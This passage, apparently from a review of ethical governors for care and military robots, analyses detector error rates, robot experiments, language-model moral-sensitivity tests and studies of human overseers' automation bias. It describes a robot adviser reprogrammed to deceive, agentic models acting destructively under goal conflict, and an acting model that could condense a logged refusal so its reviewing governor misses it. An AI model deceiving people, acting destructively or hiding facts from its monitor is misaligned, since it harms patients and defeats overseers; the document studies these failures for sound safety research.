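| Allow everything | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Veto every alert | 5 | 497.5 | 5,475 |
| Ask about every alert | 14 | 99.5 | 3,480 |

Vetoing every alert stops the largest number of risky actions, but it leads to a greater loss than having no governor because it blocks eleven harmless actions for each risky one. Asking leads to the lowest loss here, even with an operator who misses a fifth of the real risks. This ranking is sensitive to the loss assigned to each outcome. If the loss from blocking a harmless action were 5 instead of 10, vetoing and asking would lead to almost the same loss.

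If only five of the 10,000 actions were risky, the same detector would raise about 504 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. With these losses, letting the action go ahead after an alert would have the lowest expected loss. An operator who stopped reading the alerts would therefore be acting reasonably on average, but the patients affected by the four or five real ones would be harmed.

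Even a perfect operator would prevent only 45 of the 50 risky actions, because the detector would not flag the other five. A detector that missed about a third of the risks, as the robot-arm governor did, would flag about 34 of the 50, and an operator who stopped 80% of those would prevent about 27.

The formula for asking does not help with actions the detector misses, because it uses the governor's own estimate of p, which can be far from the truth. Even with a nurse who never makes mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when p is above c/L, here 0.02. Suppose an armed robot has no category for funerals and gives an attack on mourners in an open field a p of 0.001. By its own calculation, it should fire without asking, no matter how good the human's judgment is.

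Penalties for uncertainty have the same weakness. Batzorig and colleagues add a term to their filter that grows as the machine becomes less confident about whether an action is acceptable. This makes the machine more cautious when it is uncertain, but the term barely increases when the machine is confident and wrong.

Designers could lower the threshold for asking, but in the example the unflagged actions include only five risks among more than 9,000 harmless actions. Asking about all the unflagged actions would overwhelm the operator with questions. Designers could also have the operator check a random sample of the actions the governor let through, but a sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five risks.

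## Experiments on machines: do they notice ethical risk?

Every proof about a governor starts from a description of the situation, which someone or something has to produce. Experiments on how well machines do this have tested three abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a care robot's program is told that a patient refused a pill because it made her sick, and has to decide whether the robot may hide the pill in her soup. The program only has to judge a case that somebody has already described. If it instead receives the day's log, with meal times, room temperatures and a remark that she "left the white one again", it has to notice the possible refusal before it can judge anything. If the log doesn't show whether she refused the pill or forgot it, the program also has to recognise that its judgement is unreliable.

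A governor that only permits or vetoes actions must detect an ethical risk and judge whether the action is acceptable. One that can ask a human must also detect when its judgement is unreliable, or it will ask about the wrong cases. Experiments on robots mostly test judgement rather than detection, because the experimenters label the danger in advance.

### A robot that looks ten seconds ahead

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. The robot, A, has to reach a goal on the far side of a hole. A second robot, H, stands in for a human and rolls straight towards the hole. For each action open to A, the engine simulates what would happen to both robots and rates the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The group illustrates the idea with four actions:

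| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, which here means moving ahead and to the right, at the risk of a collision.

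In the physical experiment, the engine ran on a laptop and started afresh every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second, enough to follow about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When the group added H, A left its route in every run and drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole. The "collision" in the table was therefore a near miss. A person might step around the robot and continue towards the hole, so the perfect score depends partly on how the group programmed H.

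The group then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that A saved one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A had time to save one, but sometimes lost that time by dithering between the two. A simple rule like "always go for the robot on the left" would probably have done better, since A never failed when it had only one robot to save.

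A dithers because its engine keeps no memory of its last prediction, so nothing commits A to a rescue it has begun. The same feature helps A elsewhere by letting the engine correct its errors quickly, such as when H strays from a straight line. When A did save a robot, it was usually because small differences in starting positions and times had made the engine register one danger before the other. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

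A detected the danger to both robots in the two-robot trial, so it failed in choosing how to respond. Detection was fairly easy because the experimenters gave A the position of the hole, which was a virtual square, and overhead cameras tracked every robot. A did predict for itself that H would reach the hole, but its map was fixed in advance, and it could not have responded to a hazard missing from that map.

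Simulating movement also reveals only some kinds of harm. Dennis and Fisher point out that it is poor at detecting risks to a person's free will or predicting how information will spread among relatives and health workers. For example, a consequence engine could predict that a patient will trip over a cable, but not that a message to her son will break a promise.

Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), because it follows hard-coded rules about harm and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still classes it as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents, because it simulates consequences and applies ethical rules to them.

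### The same prediction, used to help or to deceive

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later built an add-on "Ethical Layer" for humanoid robots. Their paper *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four experiments in which the layer protected a second humanoid, which again stood in for a human. They then adapted the layer for the shell game, in which one robot advises another on which of two buttons to press. They needed to change little to make the adviser competitive or deceptive, as they explain in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016).

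About once a second, the adviser extends the player's path to predict which button she is approaching. It then simulates five actions of its own: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action it predicts where both robots will end up, and it scores each end position by

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance from the wrong button. If d is in metres, a robot that ends on the wrong button scores 0.08 and one that ends a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code then determines whose score counts:

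| Version | The adviser maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's score | Points to the right button if she heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Points to the wrong button if she heads for the right one |

All three versions make the same predictions. The aggressive adviser must predict where the player is going and what would make her lose as accurately as the helpful one does. A high score on a test of noticing ethical risk is therefore not evidence that a machine will use what it notices to protect anyone.

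The adviser has to notice little in this game, because the experimenters told it which button was right and its prediction module assumed that the player always goes where the adviser points. Each diagram of the results overlays three runs, which is enough to demonstrate the code but not to estimate how often it would fail.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

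### Shouting, shame and a masked face

Shim and Arkin's governor for Parkinson's patients and their carers has a harder recognition problem. The disease can reduce movement in a patient's face, so her carer may no longer see whether she is hurt or joking, and their relationship can deteriorate. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot designed to protect the dignity of both people. Its governor monitors how they treat each other, instead of checking another program's proposals, and intervenes only when one of them oversteps a limit.

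One component turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements. A set of rules then selects a response, such as a spoken remark or a gesture. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the rules draw on guides to occupational therapy, whereas his military governor used the laws of war. His examples of overstepping were the patient and carer starting to yell at each other, or one of them starting to leave the room.

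A robot can detect yelling with a microphone, but yelling is unreliable evidence of an ethical problem. A carer may raise his voice because the patient is hard of hearing, or leave the room to fetch her a glass of water, and the robot would then interrupt unnecessarily. A robot that listens only for yelling would also miss a carer who humiliates the patient quietly. Arkin told Weng that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged", particularly the patient's. His group therefore models the patient's shame and embarrassment and the carer's empathy, so that the robot can give subtler signals before a quarrel escalates. But the patient's illness hides some of the expressions from which a carer or a robot could infer shame.

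Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes the user study. The group staged several situations with a humanoid robot, recorded the robot's interventions and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older. It interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately and used their answers to evaluate the model and improve the rules. In early 2017, Arkin said his group was testing the governor with people aged 50 or older and hoped to work with Parkinson's patients in the final year of the grant.

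The interviews tested the governor's judgement in situations that its designers had staged, so they provide little evidence about its ability to notice unstaged ones. Someone watching a video can judge whether a remark was tactful or came too early, but not how many insults the robot would miss in a month in somebody's home, or how many harmless arguments it would interrupt.

### A robot arm that reads its instructions

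The robot-arm governor of March 2026 takes written language as its input instead of coordinates or raised voices. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the "commonsense" part of ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acts that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a fifth of the collection for testing. The test measures how well the model judges acts that somebody has already described, which is a limited form of noticing ethical risk.

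Besides missing about a third of the unacceptable acts, the model wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, or 22%. If 50 in 10,000 actions were risky, as in the earlier example, a governor with these error rates would stop about 2,150 harmless actions to catch 34 risky ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe their governor as a conservative safety filter, but the underlying model errs more often by letting unacceptable acts through than by flagging acceptable ones.

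The model's confidence also seems to be a poor guide to whether its verdicts are right. During training, its loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the test examples. A model that gave every act a 50% chance of being unacceptable would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. By the end of training, the model's test loss was therefore worse than if it had always answered 50%, although most of its verdicts were right. It must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers.

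The risk scores support the same conclusion. If the variance in the governor's formula is the usual sample variance, an act that the model is certain is safe scores 0.10, and one that it is certain is unsafe scores 0.70. The published scores cluster at about 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 0.70, so for most acts the term meant to register uncertainty adds almost nothing. Few scores lie between the two clusters, so lowering the threshold would not help much unless it went so low that the governor stopped nearly everything.

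The developers tried the governor on simulated robot-arm tasks and report that descriptions involving possible physical harm consistently produced higher scores. However, the governor evaluates only the description, and the developers leave detecting physical hazards to other safety systems. It would treat "Hand the patient a glass of water" as harmless even if the patient could not swallow safely.

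### Judging cases that someone has written up

Larger language models can read a whole nursing log, so a designer could use one to look for facts that no list of cues includes. But most tests of their moral abilities begin with a short story about an ethical problem. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that the writer of such a story has already picked out much of what matters. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, so the reader can assume that whatever remains is important. The writer also uses words such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and ends by asking which of two things somebody should do.

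They first tested six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) on 12 published stories of this kind. The models had to list the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. They gave the same questions to 22 members of the public, then had 590 other people compare the answers in pairs.

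No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five questions, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. This is more impressive because the researchers compared the models with the best of four to six human answers to each story. But the stories had already been published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

A good score on familiar cases may also reflect learned patterns of wording. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work by others in which rewording a case, without changing its moral content, reversed models' moral verdicts. They compare a model that only predicts people's verdicts to a program that predicts how people answer sums, which would also reproduce people's mistakes.

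The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can represent people's overall responses to classic dilemmas, but are more rigid and absolute than humans in tests of flexibility and moral common sense. Prompts that lead a model through the kind of reasoning people use can bridge this gap. In a governor, rigidity would cause needless vetoes. For example, a governor that treated every untruth as a lie might stop a care robot from playing along with a patient's joke.

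### Finding the facts that matter

In their second experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They tested the same six models against a new group of members of the public and professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers.

The results come as a coefficient β for each model, relative to the public's answers. The chance that someone prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so zero means an even contest. Converted in this way, the significant results for picking out morally relevant features are:

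| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the public at weighing the features they found. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues take this to mean that the models could reason about moral facts but were weaker at finding them, and that ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this weakness.

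That reading is plausible, but the drop between the two columns could have other causes, because the researchers changed the stories, the human answers and the people comparing them all at once. The human answers were again the best of several, so Claude's 41% doesn't mean that it did worse than a typical person. The standard for choosing a winner was also not very clear. On average, 73% of the people who saw the same pair agreed on the winner, while the average majority would be about 64% if groups of eight chose at random. The philosophers did no better than the public, either because they are no better at finding such facts or because the people comparing the answers didn't reward that skill.

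A year later, some of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Their test, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases. Each model lists the morally relevant features of a case, and then does so again after the researchers have added one of these kinds of noise:

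- an unrelated story with a positive, neutral or negative mood, taken from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026)
- details within the case that make no moral difference to it
- an earlier chat about something else

A model that tracks what matters should list much the same features both times. To measure this, the researchers convert each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If f₁ to fₙ are the features in one list and the g's are those in the other, the score is

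S = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, gⱼ)

The formula takes each feature's closest match in the other list and averages the similarities. The researchers also compared answers to unrelated cases, which gave each model a floor between 0.57 and 0.69. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, and each scored at least about 0.16 above its own floor in every condition. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

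This is good evidence that irrelevant text did not disrupt the newer models' answers, but weaker evidence that the models would find the one fact a governor needs. For example, a model might list ten features of a clean case, including that the patient refused. If the model omits the refusal after noise is added, and the closest match to it is only 0.61 while the other nine features match at 0.86, the score is still 0.835. The researchers also pooled three answers to each version of a case, so a feature counts as found even if the model missed it in two of them.

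Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic list for every version of a case would appear perfectly stable. The test compares a model's answers with each other, so overlooking the refusal in both the clean and the noisy version does not lower its score. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with humans for the quality of answers to clean cases, and they made no new comparison for these eight models.

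The cases also resemble the written-up stories that the researchers had criticised in 2025. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, wrote the cases. The researchers kept only those with at least as much moral as non-moral vocabulary, and favoured the clearest examples. The added details then diluted the moral vocabulary but did not necessarily remove it. So the two studies don't really conflict, because the older models did worse than selected human answers when the cues were gone, while the newer ones gave stable answers when many of the cues may still have been there.

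Noise changed how many features most models listed, but the researchers did not report whether the number rose or fell. The direction matters for a governor because a shorter list may mean missed risks, while a longer one may mean needless vetoes.

Both studies also ask the models to identify the morally relevant features, whereas a night nurse reading a log gets no such prompt. A more realistic test of a governor would give it many days of logs without mentioning ethics, hide a refusal in a few of them, and count both the refusals it missed and the ordinary days on which it raised an alarm.

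### Missing facts and the decision to ask

Sometimes the important fact is missing from the log. The fifth question in *Discerning What Matters* tests whether a model can identify such gaps. On the published stories, answers from DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini were preferred to the human answers about 54% to 55% of the time. On the new stories, only Gemini's answers beat the human ones, although Gemini was also one of the three models that did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. A model can evidently identify what is missing without a good grasp of the facts it was given.

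The models were asked to suggest further information and lost nothing by suggesting too much. But a robot that messages a nurse at three in the morning disturbs the nurse. It should ask then whether the patient refused the pill or forgot it if the answer would change what it does, but a question about the pill's brand can wait until morning. The experiment did not test whether the models could tell urgent questions from ones that can wait, or whether they would have withheld judgement until they had an answer.

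*Act or Escalate?* (2026) looks more directly at when a machine should ask a human, though it covers automated decisions in general, not moral ones specifically. A person delegates a task to a language model, which makes a prediction and then either acts on it or hands the decision back to the person. As in Chow's rule, the model should hand the decision back when its confidence falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble it is to ask. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate.

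Suppose the human is reliable, a mistake carries a penalty of 10 points, and asking a question carries a penalty of 2. The model should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time but estimates 90% will act, with an expected penalty of 3 points instead of the 2 for asking. If it is right 90% of the time but estimates 70%, it will ask and lose 2 points, when acting would have lost 1 on average.

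*Act or Escalate?* reports that language models systematically overestimate or underestimate their accuracy, depending on the model and the subject. Overconfident models act when they should ask a human, and underconfident ones ask when they could decide themselves. Replacing the language model inside a governor could therefore change how often it disturbs the nurse, even if the ethical rules stay the same. The paper recommends measuring this behaviour before deployment and training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and the consequences of each choice.

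The measurement is harder in moral cases, because checking whether a model is right 70% of the time requires known correct answers. Hard cases may have them, at least where people broadly agree. In a strict dilemma, though, a model might be quite sure that both duties bind, so low confidence would be the wrong trigger for asking a human. The governor would need to detect the conflict between the duties, as GRACE can when two reasons in its store have no ranking.

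### From recognising a risk to acting on it

A model that recognises a moral problem in a written case may still ignore it while carrying out a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a gap between knowing and doing that widens once a model acts as an agent. In stress tests set in hypothetical companies and in open-ended interactive settings, models that scored well on tests of moral judgement could act destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure. Kilov and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about behaviour from MORPH-1K, because it tests reasoning about written cases.

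*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' failures in morally charged contexts as evidence against robust moral competence, even if their answers can sometimes look appropriate or persuasive. For designing a governor, it is more useful to know what kind of failure occurred. A model that failed to notice the refused pill needs better information or a better reading of the situation, while one that noticed the refusal and hid the pill in the soup anyway needs something to stop it.

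The second failure supports having a separate governor. A second model that only reviews proposals does not have to finish the medication round, so it has less reason to explain away a concern, and language models do best in these tests at judging written cases. But the governor can only review what reaches it. If the acting model condenses "left the white one again" to "medication round complete", the governor will correctly judge that sentence to be harmless and will not ask the nurse.

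## Experiments on human operators who receive the question

Suppose the governor detects the refused pill and messages the nurse. This helps the patient only if the nurse decides better than the governor would have alone. The message may include the governor's suggestion, which can change her answer. Whether asking is worthwhile therefore depends on the nurse's error rate after she has read the message.

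Psychologists have studied two ways in which people misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the advice without adequate checking, which could lead a nurse to approve whatever the governor suggested. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement, which could lead a nurse to overrule the governor when it was right.

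### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

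Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on what they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated these probabilities of changing an answer, with other factors held constant:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
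| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They explain the rise and fall as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If that is right, a nurse with one afternoon's introduction to the care robot might defer to it more than a nurse with none.

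The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants' levels of experience, so experienced participants may have differed in other ways. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, which leaves little data at the top of the knowledge scale. Much of the advice was also right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A more useful result is that, among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

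The task was also too hard for most people. Even with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the machine's, but a nurse who knows her patient has good reason to.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) set a task that people could do reasonably well. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile, after a reminder that mistakes could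 kill children.

The group ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and with 423 online:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the laboratory, the participants' error rate rose from 28% to 46% when the robot disagreed. In the earlier sleeping-pill example, asking a human stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of 39%. With the losses in that example, asking these participants would have been worthwhile only without the robot's opinion.

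The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants followed a physically present humanoid about as often as a projected one, and when a machine showed its verdict only in a text box, they still changed 65% of the answers it contradicted. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence and were not merely being polite.

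Because the robot's advice was random, following it was bound to make a fairly accurate person less accurate. Following a robot that was right 90% of the time would have improved participants' results. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were correct, so the experiment shows that people will follow a bad adviser when they have no way to find out that it is bad. A nurse may likewise never learn whether a pill she approved did any harm.

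### Overseeing a program that discriminates

Members of the public may be poor stand-ins for people who make such decisions at work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game about repaying borrowed money, then trained programs to predict who would perform well.

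Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had recommendations from a "generic" program that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted.

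The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic program from causing discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and participants overrode the fair program's suggestions to fit preferences like these.

Participants followed the AI in about 55% of their choices, slightly more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between two applicants, so they were not obeying it blindly. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, wrote in an early account that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But they ignored the discriminatory program no more than the fair one, which is the problem for oversight.

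The payments may explain part of this. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums or repaid more money, and earned nothing for being fair. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A nurse would face a similar conflict if her employer asked her to respect patients' refusals but judged her by how many pills they took.

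### Advice on moral questions

An experimenter can tell when advice has misled someone about whether an aircraft is friendly, but moral cases often have no agreed answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this difficulty for the legal duty to oversee AI, because it is hard to establish that automation bias affected a decision if nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by giving two groups opposite advice about the same case, since the groups would answer alike if the advice had no influence.

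Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used the trolley problem to test how ChatGPT's advice affects people's moral judgments. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, it will kill the five unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Two weeks after its release in 2022, ChatGPT had produced arguments both for and against sacrificing one life to save five. Each participant read one of these arguments and then judged one version of the case.

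The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Half the participants were told that the advice came from a chatbot, and the rest that it came from "a moral advisor". The stated source made almost no difference, although in the bridge version the chatbot had less influence than the moral advisor, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

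When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read, so some of them must have been mistaken. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without the advice.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it measures how much people's answers differed between the two opposite pieces of advice, not how far either one moved people from their own view. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who barely noticed the advice were presumably less affected by it, so its average effect across all participants may have been smaller.

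Ikeda (2024) followed this up with two studies of 1,925 participants in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, whereas trust in AI made no difference. A care home therefore could not protect itself just by choosing nurses who say they distrust the robot.

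### Three months with the same adviser

A nurse would get to know her robot, which might change its influence on her. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work on simulated command tasks for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human. At the end, each cadet chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to the reverse (4 million deaths).

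The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, which moved the median from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale (effect size r = 0.58). Of the cadets advised by the robot, 49% changed their choice, compared with 48% of those advised by the human. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About a third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first.

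Some cadets in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group's judgments shifted as much as those of the group advised by a human. Hardly any cadets said they were following orders. Most gave moral reasons that matched the latest advice, such as the lower death toll or the innocence of civilians. When a machine escalates a decision to a nurse, a well-argued reply is therefore weak evidence that she reached her view independently.

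All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered the question three times without advice. Some of the change in their answers may have come from thinking again, and some of the shift back from regretting the first change. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between robot and human advisers.

Researchers know less about how advice affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that a decision is their own. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a theoretical paper, predicts that AI suggestions will weaken this feeling without changing how people relate to the decision's outcome, and proposes ways to test this. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 80% of participants thought they would have judged the same way without the advice. If anything, this counts against the prediction, but the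 researchers didn't ask participants how much the decision felt like their own.

An AI adviser can also keep influencing people's judgments after it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. In the third, participants kept making the AI's characteristic errors after the experimenters took it away, and extended them to ambiguous images. If a care home switched off a faulty governor, its nurses might still repeat the governor's errors.

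### Remedies

Designers could make people decide before they see the machine's suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Tossell and colleagues all did this, and Holbrook's participants still gave up more than half of the answers that the robot contradicted. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they show only that deciding first is not enough.

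Holbrook and colleagues recommend going further with "cognitive forcing", designing the task so that people have to think. For example, the machine might require a period of deliberation before it gives advice, or advise only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its task was planning healthy meals. In a care home, every question would also take minutes longer to answer.

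Extra time helps only if people also have relevant information to consider. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the mark they were trying to remember. A nurse deciding about a pill should therefore get the patient's chart as well as more time.

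General warnings have had little effect. Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible, Gaudeul and colleagues warned people about discrimination, and Krügel and colleagues told people that their advice came from a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn described some AI advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, which changed the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have made anyone more accurate. A governor that showed its uncertainty about each case would give the nurse more useful information if its confidence was accurate, but these experiments did not test that.

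Some indirect evidence suggests that training helps. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original experiment. They compared only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

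The cadets had training in military decisions and in AI, but the experimenters did not assign that training. They also tested the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage.

Training may also teach people to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that training does not cure algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals (1,592 and 516 rounds) roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If so, the 45% includes rounds in which participants were already right and kept their answer after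 the AI agreed.

An opposing argument had a large effect on Tossell's cadets, but it may only have replaced one influence with another. Tossell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, presenting the competing values together so that neither comes last. For the refused pill, the governor would show the nurse the cases for respecting the refusal and for intervening together.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic had counted, but still followed both programs equally. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends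 showing decision-makers data on their own past choices and possible biases, another measure that the experiment did not test.

### Rare questions after long quiet periods

Most of these participants made all their decisions in one short sitting, which took about five minutes for Krügel's participants and about twelve for the West Point cadets. They knew that a decision was coming and had nothing else to do. Tossell's cadets worked with their adviser for much longer, but they too answered the moral question in a dedicated session. A night nurse, by contrast, might get one question from the governor in a week, in the middle of another task, and would first have to work out what it was about.

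Short sessions also leave out one kind of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Their experiment measured only errors of commission. Omissions may matter more with a governor that asks only about selected cases, because a nurse may assume her patients are fine when it doesn't ask about them.

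The laboratory machines were also wrong far more often than anyone would accept in a care home, and Holbrook's robot was no better than chance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good governor's rare errors might therefore get less scrutiny than these experiments suggest.

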